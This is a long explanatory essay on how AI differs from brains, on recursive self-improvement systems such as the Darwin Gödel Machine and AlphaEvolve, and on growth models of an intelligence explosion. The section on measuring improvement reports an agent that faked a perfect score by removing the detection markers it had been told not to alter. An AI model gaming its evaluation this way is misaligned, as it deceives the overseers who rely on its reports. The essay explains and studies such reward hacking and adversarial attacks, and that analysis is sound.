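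The resemblance may also be shallow. Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025), in *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, found that brain activity during vision aligns with language models. But *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* found that this kind of alignment depends much more on which concepts a caption mentions than on how the sentence combines them. The match is also uneven. Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, had people and five language models rate 766 words on ten aspects of meaning. The larger models' ratings were closer to people's, but gaps remained, especially for emotion, social content and whether something is alive.

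AI systems can get better at a task while becoming less like a brain, as has happened with systems that recognise objects in photographs. As these systems became more accurate, they at first got better at predicting the activity of neurons in monkeys' brains. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) shows that this stopped at about 70% accuracy on the photograph collection ImageNet. Beyond that point, the more accurate systems predicted the activity less well. In the same study, people marked the parts of each picture that helped them recognise the object. The most accurate systems relied increasingly on other things, such as backgrounds and even watermarks.

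Even a good match between an AI model and one brain region may be weak evidence that the model works like a brain. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, looked at how each visual region relates to all the others, a pattern that varies very little from person to person. Top-ranked models often failed to reproduce this pattern.

Some researchers expect the differences between AI and the brain to shrink. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, increasingly capable models come to represent things in the same way, perhaps because they all learn about the same world. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds that much of the reported similarity was an artefact of the networks' width and depth. The similarity that remains is in which items are close neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*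 (2026) finds similarity in larger groupings too, but much less in distances. For example, two models might both put wolves next to dogs but differ in how much closer dogs are to wolves than to cats. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained networks with random parameters scored 0.864 on one common similarity scale, while trained ones scored only 0.612, so networks can look alike just because engineers built them to the same plan.

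### Why unlikeness doesn't make AI harmless or useless

Suppose that AI works very differently from a brain and always will. This would not by itself make AI less important, for a reason that takes two premises:

1. A system's effects on the world depend on what it does.
2. Different mechanisms can perform the same function.

It follows that a system can have the same effects as a human mind without working like one.

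The first premise is close to a truism. Someone who loses a job because a program does it more cheaply is just as badly off whether or not the program works like a human brain. But "what it does" has to cover everything the system does, including its mistakes and its behaviour in untested situations.

Philosophers call the second premise multiple realisability. Hilary Putnam made it famous in the 1960s by arguing that very different nervous systems could be in the same mental state. Clocks, for example, can keep time with a pendulum, a spring or a quartz crystal, and crows and octopuses solve problems without a neocortex. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing pointed out that Babbage's planned computer had no electrical parts but could in principle do any calculation that an electronic one can. He concluded that the use of electricity in both brains and computers is a "very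 superficial similarity", and advised looking for similarities of function instead.

The argument shows only that we can't dismiss AI as unimportant just because it doesn't work like a brain. It does not establish that AI can do everything a brain does, or even any particular thing. To determine that, we have to look at the machine's performance.

Turing also considered machines that think differently from people. In his imitation game, a machine tries to pass for a human in a written conversation. He worried that the game might be unfair to machines. He pointed out that a man pretending to be a machine would soon give himself away by slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and that a machine might likewise fail to pass for a person even though it does something that deserves to be called thinking. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but said it need not trouble anyone if a machine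 does play the game well. Someone who dismisses AI because it differs from people makes the mistake he was worried about.

AI is usually compared to flight. For centuries, inventors tried to imitate birds. Ford, of the research institute IHMC, argued in a talk abstract published by Auburn University (2019) that the Wright brothers succeeded by asking about lift and stability rather than feathers and flapping. The same laws of aerodynamics apply to natural and artificial wings. The textbook chapter *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence* compares the question "Can computers really think?" with "Can airplanes really fly?"

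The comparison between AI and aeroplanes is weaker than it looks. Engineers can use aerodynamics to work out what a wing has to do, but there is no comparable theory of intelligence for building a mind. Ford suggests that computation may be to thought what air is to flight, but no one has shown this. Aeroplanes also can't land on a branch or repair themselves as birds can, so they are no substitute for a bird if someone needs those abilities. It is also unclear whether the Wrights learned anything from birds. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Wilbur mentioned watching them in an 1899 letter, but that Orville later said the brothers had learned nothing original that way. He compared it to learning a trick from a magician, because you see how it is done only once you know what to look for.

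The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made a similar comparison in a 1984 speech, *The threats to computing science*. He said that whether machines can think is "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". People often quote this in support of powerful AI, but Dijkstra was complaining about exaggerated faith in computers, including the belief that they can do everything better and more cheaply than people. His remark is about word choice, since a submarine can sink a ship whether or not we say it swims. But how it moves still matters, because its propeller makes a noise that a fish's tail does not, and an enemy can listen for it.

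### The man in the room

The most famous argument that mechanism matters is Searle's Chinese room, from 1980. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes someone who speaks only English, locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching one set of symbols with another. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. By following the rules, the person passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding any Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the broader conclusion is that minds must result from biological processes, which computers can at best simulate.

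The standard reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rules, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, and would still not know what the symbols mean. His opponents think this only moves the system inside the man.

Intuitions about Searle's Chinese room may be unreliable because the scale is so hard to imagine. A language model with 70 billion parameters performs about 140 billion simple operations to produce one token. A man doing one operation per second without a break would need about 4,400 years to produce one. It is far from obvious what a process that large could understand. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* goes further and says that language models have fatally undermined Searle's argument. Searle could reply that the numbers in a language model are just more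 symbols, and that having billions of them does not give them meaning.

We can judge AI's importance without settling this dispute, because Searle himself assumes that the room gives perfect answers. If a patient asks it which medicine to take and it answers correctly, the patient recovers. A simulated calculator gives real sums because its output is information, whereas a simulated storm, as Searle liked to point out, leaves nobody wet. Similarly, the programs that checked the Riemann proof could do so whether or not its author understood it.

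### Parrots and black boxes

In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots". They meant that a model strings together pieces of language according to probabilities learned from text, without reference to meaning.

If the objection is that models only repeat and recombine phrases, it no longer fits the evidence. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found that features representing Texas were active before it answered Austin. When they swapped these for features representing California, the model answered Sacramento. A system that had only memorised the sentence would have no separate step to swap. In another test, the model chose "rabbit" as the last word of the second line of a rhyming couplet before it started writing that line. No text contained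 a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a model to repeat.

A defender of the phrase "stochastic parrot" can still argue that a model's words have no meaning of their own. A model trained only on text has never seen Dallas, and perhaps its word "Dallas" refers to a city only because people use it that way. This may be right, but it is close to Searle's point, and the model's effects are the same either way. Bender, Gebru and colleagues also thought such models could do harm. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warned that people would mistake fluent text for the work of a mind that meant it.

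In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, the pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci (2026) raises a newer objection. Chen and colleagues had treated people and language models as black boxes and compared their outputs, a symmetry Vannacci calls "fictitious". He argues that intelligence is the only explanation available for human behaviour, because nobody fully knows how the mind produces it. Engineers built language models, however, and the models' operating principle, the statistical optimisation of token prediction, already explains what they do. Establishing AGI, he concludes, would require evidence that this known mechanism alone cannot fully account for the system's behaviour.

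Token prediction describes how developers train a model, not the method the model ends up using. Knowing that Claude 3.5 Haiku had learned to predict text did not reveal that it adds numbers by combining an estimate with a last digit. Likewise, knowing that natural selection shaped the brain does not explain how anyone plays chess. Vannacci's standard would also, strangely, require people to stop calling themselves intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely.

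He is right, though, that the same output can be evidence of different things. A law exam tests only a tiny part of what a lawyer has to do, and the examiners trust that someone who passes can do the rest. That works for people because their abilities tend to go together, but as with IQ scores, it may not work for a machine.

### When an unusual method fails

Holm and Banerjee (2024), in *Intelligence in animals, humans and machines*, give two examples from image recognition. A program that has learned to recognise cows from photographs may fail when the cow is on a beach, because it has learned to look for a pasture. Another program, meant to detect cancer, relied on whether the picture contained a ruler, since the cancerous examples did. Both could score very well on photographs like the ones they had learned from, but their reliance on the wrong cue mattered as soon as the situation changed.

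Someone can also cause such failures on purpose. In an adversarial image, an attacker changes each pixel so slightly that people see no difference, but the program sees a different object. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues explained why this can work, using a simplified system that adds up its inputs. If the attacker changes every input by a small amount ε in whichever direction does the most damage, the total changes by

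ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

- ε (epsilon) is the size of the change to each input.
- |w₁| to |wₙ| are the sizes of the weights, ignoring their signs.
- n is the number of inputs.

A small colour photograph has about 150,000 inputs. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and the attacker changes each input by 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, the total moves by 0.004 × 0.01 × 150,000 = 6, which may be enough to change the answer. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by only about 0.015. A program can therefore handle ordinary grain in a photograph well but fail when an attacker has designed the grain.

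Programs can be far better than people and still have weaknesses of this kind. KataGo plays the board game Go at a superhuman level. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to find ways to beat it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) reports that this attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although it plays Go so badly that human amateurs can beat it. The attacker lets KataGo surround a group of its stones in a ring, then surrounds the ring, and KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo player. In a follow-up, the researchers tested several defences, and newly trained attackers defeated all of them.

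An ordinary opponent would hardly ever create such a ring, so KataGo's record against ordinary opponents doesn't reveal the problem. Average performance is a good guide when situations come up by chance, but it can be badly misleading when somebody picks the situation. For example, if a program that approves payments makes a mistake once in a million cases, honest customers will rarely notice, but a thief who finds that case can use it every day.

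Human-like methods might help with AI's strange failures. Linsley and colleagues trained image systems to rely on the same parts of a picture as people do. The systems then matched the activity of monkeys' neurons better, and their responses to adversarial images became more like people's. This suggests that at least some of the failures happened because the systems had worked differently from people.

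Differences between AI and the human brain can also be useful. Suppose that a doctor and a program each miss one tumour in ten. If they make the same mistakes, using both is no better than using one. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one tumour in a hundred will be missed by both. A program that worked exactly like the doctor would be much less valuable as a second opinion.

Unfamiliar methods make a system's behavior harder to predict. People guess when a colleague will need help by imagining the job from the colleague's point of view. This works poorly for a system that can prove a famous theorem but misread a roadblock, and the system's own explanation may describe a method it never used. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's term "strange intelligence" fits such a system well. It is still not safe to ignore. Holm and Banerjee point out that a killer robot need not be very intelligent to threaten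 people, and one that confuses civilians with soldiers is more dangerous because of that weakness.

### Having effects and having feelings

Whether an AI system matters for its own sake, as a person or a dog does, is a separate question from how much it affects the world. A virus can kill millions of people but has no interests that anyone could harm. A mouse has little effect on the world, but most people think it is wrong to torture one. If a being's moral importance depends on whether it can feel anything, its effects are not enough to determine that importance. A language model's statements about its feelings are also weak evidence of whether it has any, because it has learned from a huge number of human descriptions of feelings.

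Philosophers disagree about whether what a system is made of affects whether it can have experiences. Many are functionalists, who think that any system with the right organisation would have experiences, whatever its material. Chalmers supports a version of this view with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond in exactly the same way. Her behaviour never changes, so she keeps saying that she sees red and feels pain. If her experience disappeared, it would either vanish suddenly when a single neuron was replaced or fade while she sincerely insisted that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both very implausible. A critic can reply that the thought experiment assumes a chip can replace everything about a neuron that matters for experience, which is the point in dispute.

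Searle thought that brains cause consciousness through their biology, and that simulating a brain would not produce it, just as simulating a stomach does not digest food. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory also implies that the right program is not enough. It ties consciousness to how a system's physical parts affect one another, and its supporters conclude that a conventional computer would have almost none, even if it perfectly simulated a human brain. On this theory, moving a program to a differently built chip could change whether it feels anything, even if all its answers stayed the same.

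## How can software improve itself?

A surgeon could hardly rewire a brain neuron by neuron, but a programmer can change a program by editing text, and a program that writes code can do the same to itself. I. J. Good saw in 1965 where machines that design machines might lead. His argument, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) quotes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, has three steps:

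1. Suppose that people build Good's ultraintelligent machine, which outdoes them at everything intellectual, including machine design.
2. It can therefore design better machines than people can, including one better than itself, since people designed it.
3. The better machine is also a better designer, so the process repeats.

Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

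The conclusion needs one more premise, because the gains from one machine to the next might shrink. If the first gain were 10 points and each later gain were half the one before, the total gain would never exceed 20. The missing premise, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in a designer's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design. J. Storrs Hall similarly argued that even if people can build a machine as intelligent as themselves, and that machine can do the same, it does not follow that either can keep improving without limit.

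### Seed AI

Good's argument started from a machine that had already surpassed people. Yudkowsky's "seed AI" is much less capable at the start, but it can understand and change its own design. At first its programmers do nearly all the work of improving it, and it takes over more as it gets better.

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) distinguishes weak self-improvement from strong self-improvement. Human culture is an example of the weak kind. Its growth has accelerated because knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge, but the brains doing the work have stayed about the same. In strong self-improvement, the changes make the improver itself more intelligent.

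Software can work on itself without continuing to improve. An optimising compiler translates a program into machine instructions that run faster. It can make itself faster by translating its own code, but doing so again produces the same instructions because its optimisation methods have not changed. Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to contribute little in its early stages, and warned that self-improvement is not an easy way to turn an unintelligent program into an intelligent one.

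Researchers now use the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) for a process in which AI helps build better AI, which is then better at building the next. The word "self" is a little misleading because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, the loop can run through many AI agents, people, automatic tests and data centres, and no single program has to rewrite itself. Genewein and colleagues add that AI can improve its successors by producing better training data or dividing the work among specialised agents, as well as by writing better code.

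### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, worked out the strictest design for a program that improves itself:

1. Programmers give the machine a formula that scores its success, along with axioms that describe its hardware, its code and what they know about its environment.
2. While the machine does its ordinary job, one part of it searches for proofs about its own code.
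3. If it finds a proof that a certain rewrite will raise its expected score by more than further searching would, it makes the rewrite.
4. The new version carries on. It may search for proofs in a new way, because the search program is part of the code it can rewrite.

If the axioms are true, the machine never makes a change that it should have expected to be harmful. It also cannot make a small improvement that blocks a larger one it could have proved worth waiting for.

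The demand for proof is also why the Gödel machine has remained theoretical. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that if a coding agent gives itself a tool for running tests, the tool may help one language model and confuse another, depending on the model's training and its task. A proof that the tool helps would have to derive from axioms how a network with billions of parameters will behave on tasks that nobody has described yet. Searching for proofs is also slow, because there are 2^1,000 possible texts of 1,000 bits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and an interesting proof would be much longer. Some useful changes may have no proof, so a Gödel machine could not make them.

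Today's systems make a change, test it and keep it if the results are good. This works, though it allows mistakes that a Gödel machine could not make.

### What today's systems improve

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 by what the system improves:

- Its answers or its harness (393 papers). A model may criticise and revise a draft, in which case the gain disappears when the task ends. An agent may also rewrite its instructions, its notes or the code around the model, and these changes last.
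- Its training (340 papers). The model produces examples or rewards that developers use to adjust its parameters.
- Its evaluator (318 papers). The system improves the tests or judges that decide what counts as better.
- The research process (139 papers). AI invents algorithms, runs experiments or trains other models.

The other 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety. The numbers partly reflect the search terms, so they are only a rough guide to where researchers focus. In nearly all of this work, an automatic signal scores the changes, while people set the goal and check the outcome.

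Models improve little by reflecting on their own work without outside feedback. Chen, Wang and Qu describe an experiment in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds. The changes between rounds shrank by 55%, and by the end the models were mostly rewording their answers. A single outside check in the third round led them to make larger changes again. Agents also struggle to write useful instructions for themselves. On the SkillsBench benchmark, procedures written by people raised agents' success rate by 16.2 percentage points, while procedures written by models made no measurable difference.

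### Practice with an answer key

Training can make an improvement permanent. A method from 2022 called STaR has a model learn from its own successes:

1. People collect problems with known answers.
2. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for each problem.
3. A program throws away every solution with a wrong answer.
4. Training adjusts the model to make the remaining solutions more likely, and the new version returns to step 2.

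The model learns from its best attempts instead of its average ones, so a problem it used to solve one time in ten may become routine. But a right answer can come from bad reasoning. If a model reasons correctly on 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses on the rest, it will get another 15% right by luck, so more than a quarter of the correct answers it trains on will teach it bad reasoning. Later methods reduce this problem by scoring individual reasoning steps.

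STaR needs a supply of problems, and self-play removes that need. Programs for chess and Go have long learned by playing against themselves, where the rules of the game determine who wins. Absolute Zero, from 2025, does something similar with programming tasks, using one model as both proposer and solver. The proposer might write a short program and an input, and the solver then predicts the output. A computer runs the program to find the true answer.

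The solver earns a reward for each correct answer. The proposer earns more when the solver fails more often, but nothing if the solver always fails. For example, a task that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts earns the proposer 0.75. The tasks therefore get harder as the solver improves. But proposers tend to drift towards a narrow range of problems that earn high rewards, and the solver then stops learning. The "zero" in the name refers only to the practice problems, because the model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text.

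### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, leaves the language model as it is and improves a program. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection:

1. A person writes a description of the problem, a simple program that solves it badly, and an evaluator that scores any program.
2. The system picks some of the better programs it has so far and asks language models to change them.
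3. It runs the new programs and the evaluator scores them.
4. The best correct ones join the collection, and the system returns to step 2.

The system also keeps some variety, for example by letting groups of programs evolve separately, so that an early success does not displace ideas that need more time to develop. The software can still improve when most changes are useless, as long as testing takes few resources and a few changes help.

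AlphaEvolve, which runs on Google's Gemini models, found faster code for the matrix multiplications used in training them, a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, and a simpler circuit for its AI chips. Gemini therefore helped to train its own successors. Google DeepMind says the faster code cut training time by 1%, which makes the next model slightly cheaper to train but no better at finding further improvements.

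Engineers have since applied the method to code for computing with encrypted data, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes. The approach also works without Google's own software. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

People do more of the work than the four steps suggest. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months refining what they asked for, because they discovered some of the constraints on a valid solution only after seeing what the system produced.

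### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves programs that other people want. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent improves the program that makes it an agent. Zhang and colleagues started with a simple coding agent that ran on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. They then ran 80 rounds of the following loop:

1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
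2. That agent reads the records of its own attempts at benchmark tasks and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It writes the feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20% for the first one. Scores on another benchmark, Polyglot, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A human engineer might have made many of the same changes. For instance, the agent learned to view a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, and to try a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt. Keeping weaker agents was useful, because two of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their own parents.

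This rise is too large to be explained by luck, even though picking the highest scorer out of 80 agents favours lucky ones. On 200 tasks, the score of an agent that solves half of them typically varies by only three or four percentage points. The changes also helped a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19% of the tasks with the original code and 59.5% with the evolved code. The agent evolved on SWE-bench doubled the original's score on Polyglot, a benchmark not used during its evolution. However, a run took about two weeks, and the result was only about as good as the best open-source agent that people had designed.

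People supplied a good deal in all four methods, and large parts of each system stayed the same throughout:

| Method | What changes | What stays fixed | What people supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | The model's parameters | The filter and the training procedure | A trained model, problems and answers |
| Absolute Zero | The model's parameters and the tasks | The reward rules and the program that checks answers | A trained model and the types of task |
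| AlphaEvolve | A program for a given problem | The language models, the selection rules and the evaluator | The goal, a first program and the evaluator |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own code | The language model, the archive rules and the benchmark | The first agent, the tasks and their tests |

### The successors of 2026

Newer systems change some of the parts that earlier ones kept fixed. The Huxley Gödel Machine chooses parents by how well their descendants do, because an agent that scores well may still be poor at producing better agents. The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluator evolve along with the agents, because a test that was hard for the first agent may be uninformative for the hundredth.

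A system called A-Evolve-Training went beyond the harness and ran the post-training of a model with 30 billion parameters for several weeks without human help. It proposed changes to the data and the training method, started the training runs, read the results and decided what to keep. Its model came eighth out of about 4,000 on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 against 0.87 for the best human entry. Partway through, its internal score kept reaching new highs while the external score did not move, and the system began to treat a high internal score as a warning sign. Chen, Wang and Qu consider this the closest published example of AI carrying out model development from start to finish, although people chose the objective and the range of changes it could try.

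Such systems are still exceptions. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) examined 45 self-improving systems and found that 69% measured their progress against something a machine can check, such as a set of tests or an answer key. In almost all of them, the program that makes the improvements never changed.

### Knowing what counts as better

Each of these loops needs a reliable measure of improvement, because if the score can rise while the system gets worse, the loop will make it worse.

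Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that the designers did not intend. In a side experiment, researchers gave the Darwin Gödel Machine the task of stopping agents from falsely claiming to have used their tools. The researchers detected such claims using special markers in the agents' records. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite instructions not to change them.

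Stronger selection makes the problem worse. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is bad but gets full marks from the judge. The judge is still very reliable on a single answer. But if a system generates 5,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that at least one bad answer gets full marks is 1 − 0.999^5,000, or more than 99%. Researchers have found that as language models are trained against a learned judge, the true quality of their answers first rises and then falls.

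Some signals are much harder to fool than others. Chen, Wang and Qu rank proof checkers highest, followed by tests that run a program, then AI judges, and finally a model's confidence in its own answers. They find that self-improvement has gone furthest where the signal is strongest, though they call this a pattern and not a measured law. The pattern fits AI's success in mathematics. Tests are weaker than proofs because they check only what somebody thought to test, which is why software maintainers would have rejected so many AI-written fixes that passed. Confidence is the worst signal because rewarding it strengthens a model's most confident mistakes.

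Self-generated training data can also harm a model when nothing filters it. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 of the original text mentions a rare bird, and each new model learns only from 1,000 sentences written by the previous one. The chance that none of those sentences mentions the bird is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. Once the bird disappears, no later model can learn about it. Over generations, rare facts and unusual phrasings vanish in this way, and the text becomes more uniform. Shumailov and colleagues described this process, called model collapse, in *Nature* in 2024.

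Developers can prevent much of this by continuing to train on human-written text and using a reliable checker to reject bad outputs. Mathematical work by Hector Zenil suggests that a loop will degenerate if the share of outside information shrinks towards zero, but nobody knows how large a share is needed. Training can still fail with a good checker. In one study of a coding model, the success rate rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, even though the reward depended on whether its programs worked.

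Developers can guard against reward hacking too. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) recommends testing each new version on tasks that played no part in the improvement, checking that it can still do what earlier versions could, and keeping those versions so that developers can restore them. Putting the evaluator where the system cannot edit it also helps. Improving the evaluator along with the system, as the Red Queen Gödel Machine does, may keep the tests difficult, but the evaluator could also come to reward the system's mistakes.

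None of these remedies gives a system a way to decide which goal is worth pursuing. Models are still unreliable at judging research plans. When researchers gave twelve leading models 1,099 research proposals that human reviewers had assessed, the models consistently overrated the proposals' soundness. Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, regards verification as "the real gap", as Schlak reports in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (2026). Jeff Clune, who worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine and has since co-founded a company to build self-improving AI, thinks solutions to all the obstacles exist and only need refinement. In July 2026 he put the chance of success at about 10% within two years and 50% within five.

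### Better systems and better improvers

AI can help build better AI for a long time without getting any better at improving AI. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write a single round of improvement as

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

- Xₖ is the thing under improvement in round k, such as an agent's code.
- Φₖ is the feedback, such as test results.
- Iₖ is the improver, which proposes changes, evaluates them and decides which to keep.
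- Xₖ₊₁ is the improved version.

In ordinary improvement, X gets better while I stays the same. RSI requires I to get better as well. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) offers a way to tell whether it has: a successor must be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources and information. This also has to continue along a chain of successors. An experiment could test it as follows:

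1. Take an AI system and the successor it helped to build.
2. Give each of them a copy of the same program to improve, with the same computing power, information and human help.
3. Compare the two results on new tasks.
4. If the successor did better, repeat the comparison between it and its own successor.

To compare how well two systems improve software, both have to start from the same program, because the easiest improvements usually come first. Suppose system A raises a program's score from 40 to 50, and its successor B then raises it from 50 to 57. If B can raise the original program's score from 40 to 55, it is better than A, and its gain was smaller only because it started from a program that was harder to improve.

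The Darwin Gödel Machine comes fairly close to showing that software can improve its own ability to improve. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. Its progress soon tapered off, while the agents that edited themselves kept improving. This is good evidence that the edited agents had become better at editing agents, but it covers only one kind of task and 80 rounds, and the researchers did not compare successive generations of improvers on the same starting program. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) conclude in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that no system in use has convincingly improved its own ability to improve.

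The test also applies to a company whose AI writes most of its code. Its models may get better every few months because it buys more chips, hires more researchers or gives the AI more of the work. To show recursive self-improvement, the company would have to find that each new model improves the same system more than the last one did, with the same chips and staff.

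## Would self-improvement speed up or run out?

A company that ran this test might find that each new model improves the same system more than the last one did. Its progress could still slow if each improvement is harder to find than the one before. Economists have a simple model for working out which effect is stronger.

### A growth equation

Let A stand for how good AI systems are. The model is

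dA/dt = kA^r

- dA/dt is the speed at which A grows, for example in points per year.
- k is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- r is the growth exponent, which describes how strongly the current level of A affects the speed.

If r is 0, better AI doesn't speed up progress, and A rises by the same amount every year. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, so A always takes the same time to double. This is exponential growth, like compound interest. For any r, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, so doublings take longer each time if r is below 1 and less time if r is above 1.

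When r is above 1, the shrinking doubling times add up to a finite total, so A reaches infinity on a particular date. This is called hyperbolic growth. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The equation may still accurately describe a long stretch of growth before it breaks down. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) cites a 1960 model of world population, which had been growing faster and faster. The model implied that the population would be infinite by 2026. A 2019 United Nations projection has it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

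### What determines the exponent

The usual way to estimate r starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for research in general:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is now the efficiency of AI, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computing power.
- L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is how productive each one is.
- λ (lambda) is at most 1 and describes duplicated effort. If it is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because they repeat one another's work and have to coordinate.
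- β (beta) is above 0 and describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth that the same researchers achieve per year to 71% of what it was.

With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows down. Technology has still kept growing exponentially, which Jones attributes to population growth.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. If C is the available computing power, a developer can run C × A artificial researchers, because doubling the efficiency allows twice as many to run on the same chips. Replacing L with CA gives

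dA/dt = δ × (CA)^λ × A^(1−β) = δC^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

This is the first equation again, with r = 1 + λ − β. Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, each doubling of A doubles the number of researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 1.52. It also makes ideas harder to find, which multiplies the growth rate by 0.71. Together, the two effects multiply the growth rate by 1.07, so the next doubling takes about 93% as long as the last one.

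Small differences in λ − β matter enormously after a few years. In each row of this table, the first doubling takes six months:

| λ − β | r | Each doubling takes | A after one year | A after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 7% less time than the last | 4.2 times the start | 65,000 times |
| 0 | 1 | The same time | 4 times | 1,024 times |
| −0.2 | 0.8 | 15% longer than the last | 3.7 times | 95 times |

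In the first row, the doubling times add up to 0.5 / (1 − 0.933), or about 7.5 years, after which A becomes infinite. In the last row, A stays finite but still grows about a thousandfold in ten years.

Many papers instead use r for the ratio λ/β, which they call the returns to research. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the growth exponent is 1.1 but the ratio is 1.2. Both pass 1 when λ equals β, so either can be used to tell whether progress speeds up, but they give different measures of how fast.

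Ord points out that this is a model of a labour explosion, in which the artificial researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. Since AI could also work on making them cleverer, he regards the model as something of a lower limit on what might happen.

### Improvement comes in steps

These equations treat improvement as continuous, but developers have to design, train and test a system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time. It may be seconds for an agent that rewrites its own harness, months for a newly pretrained model and decades for a new way of making chips.

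Growth in steps can be extremely fast without reaching infinity. If each loop takes six months and adds A² to A, then A rises from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in two years. The continuous equation with the same numbers reaches infinity after three months. With steps, only a finite number of loops fit into any period and each adds a finite amount, so A is finite at every date.

A can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time falls towards zero fast enough. Loop times of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink too slowly, because their total grows without limit. Halving the time with each loop is fast enough. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined artificial researchers who keep doubling the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the next takes 1 year because the researchers now run twice as fast, the one after that takes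 1/2, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into 4 years. Ord proves that the size of the improvements hardly matters. If the generation time shrinks fast enough, A goes to infinity even if every loop adds only the same small amount.

But building a chip factory or training a large model takes time. If no loop can take less than three months, Solomonoff's doublings take two years, one year, six months, and then three months every time. From then on, computers get 16 times faster each year, which is still only exponential growth, with r equal to 1.

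Ord thinks that a minimum generation time is likely. If each loop also improves A by a constant percentage, an intelligence explosion would have four phases:

1. People do the research, and A grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens the generation time, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum, and A grows exponentially at a machine's pace.
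4. Improvements run out, and A levels off.

Self-improvement could plateau far below the highest possible intelligence. Silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data each have limits, and a system might get stuck at one of them before finding a way around it.

This makes growth to infinity less plausible but does little to show that self-improvement would be slow. Even if AI only made research ten times faster and progress otherwise followed the same curve, a decade of progress would take one year.

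### Estimates of the returns to research

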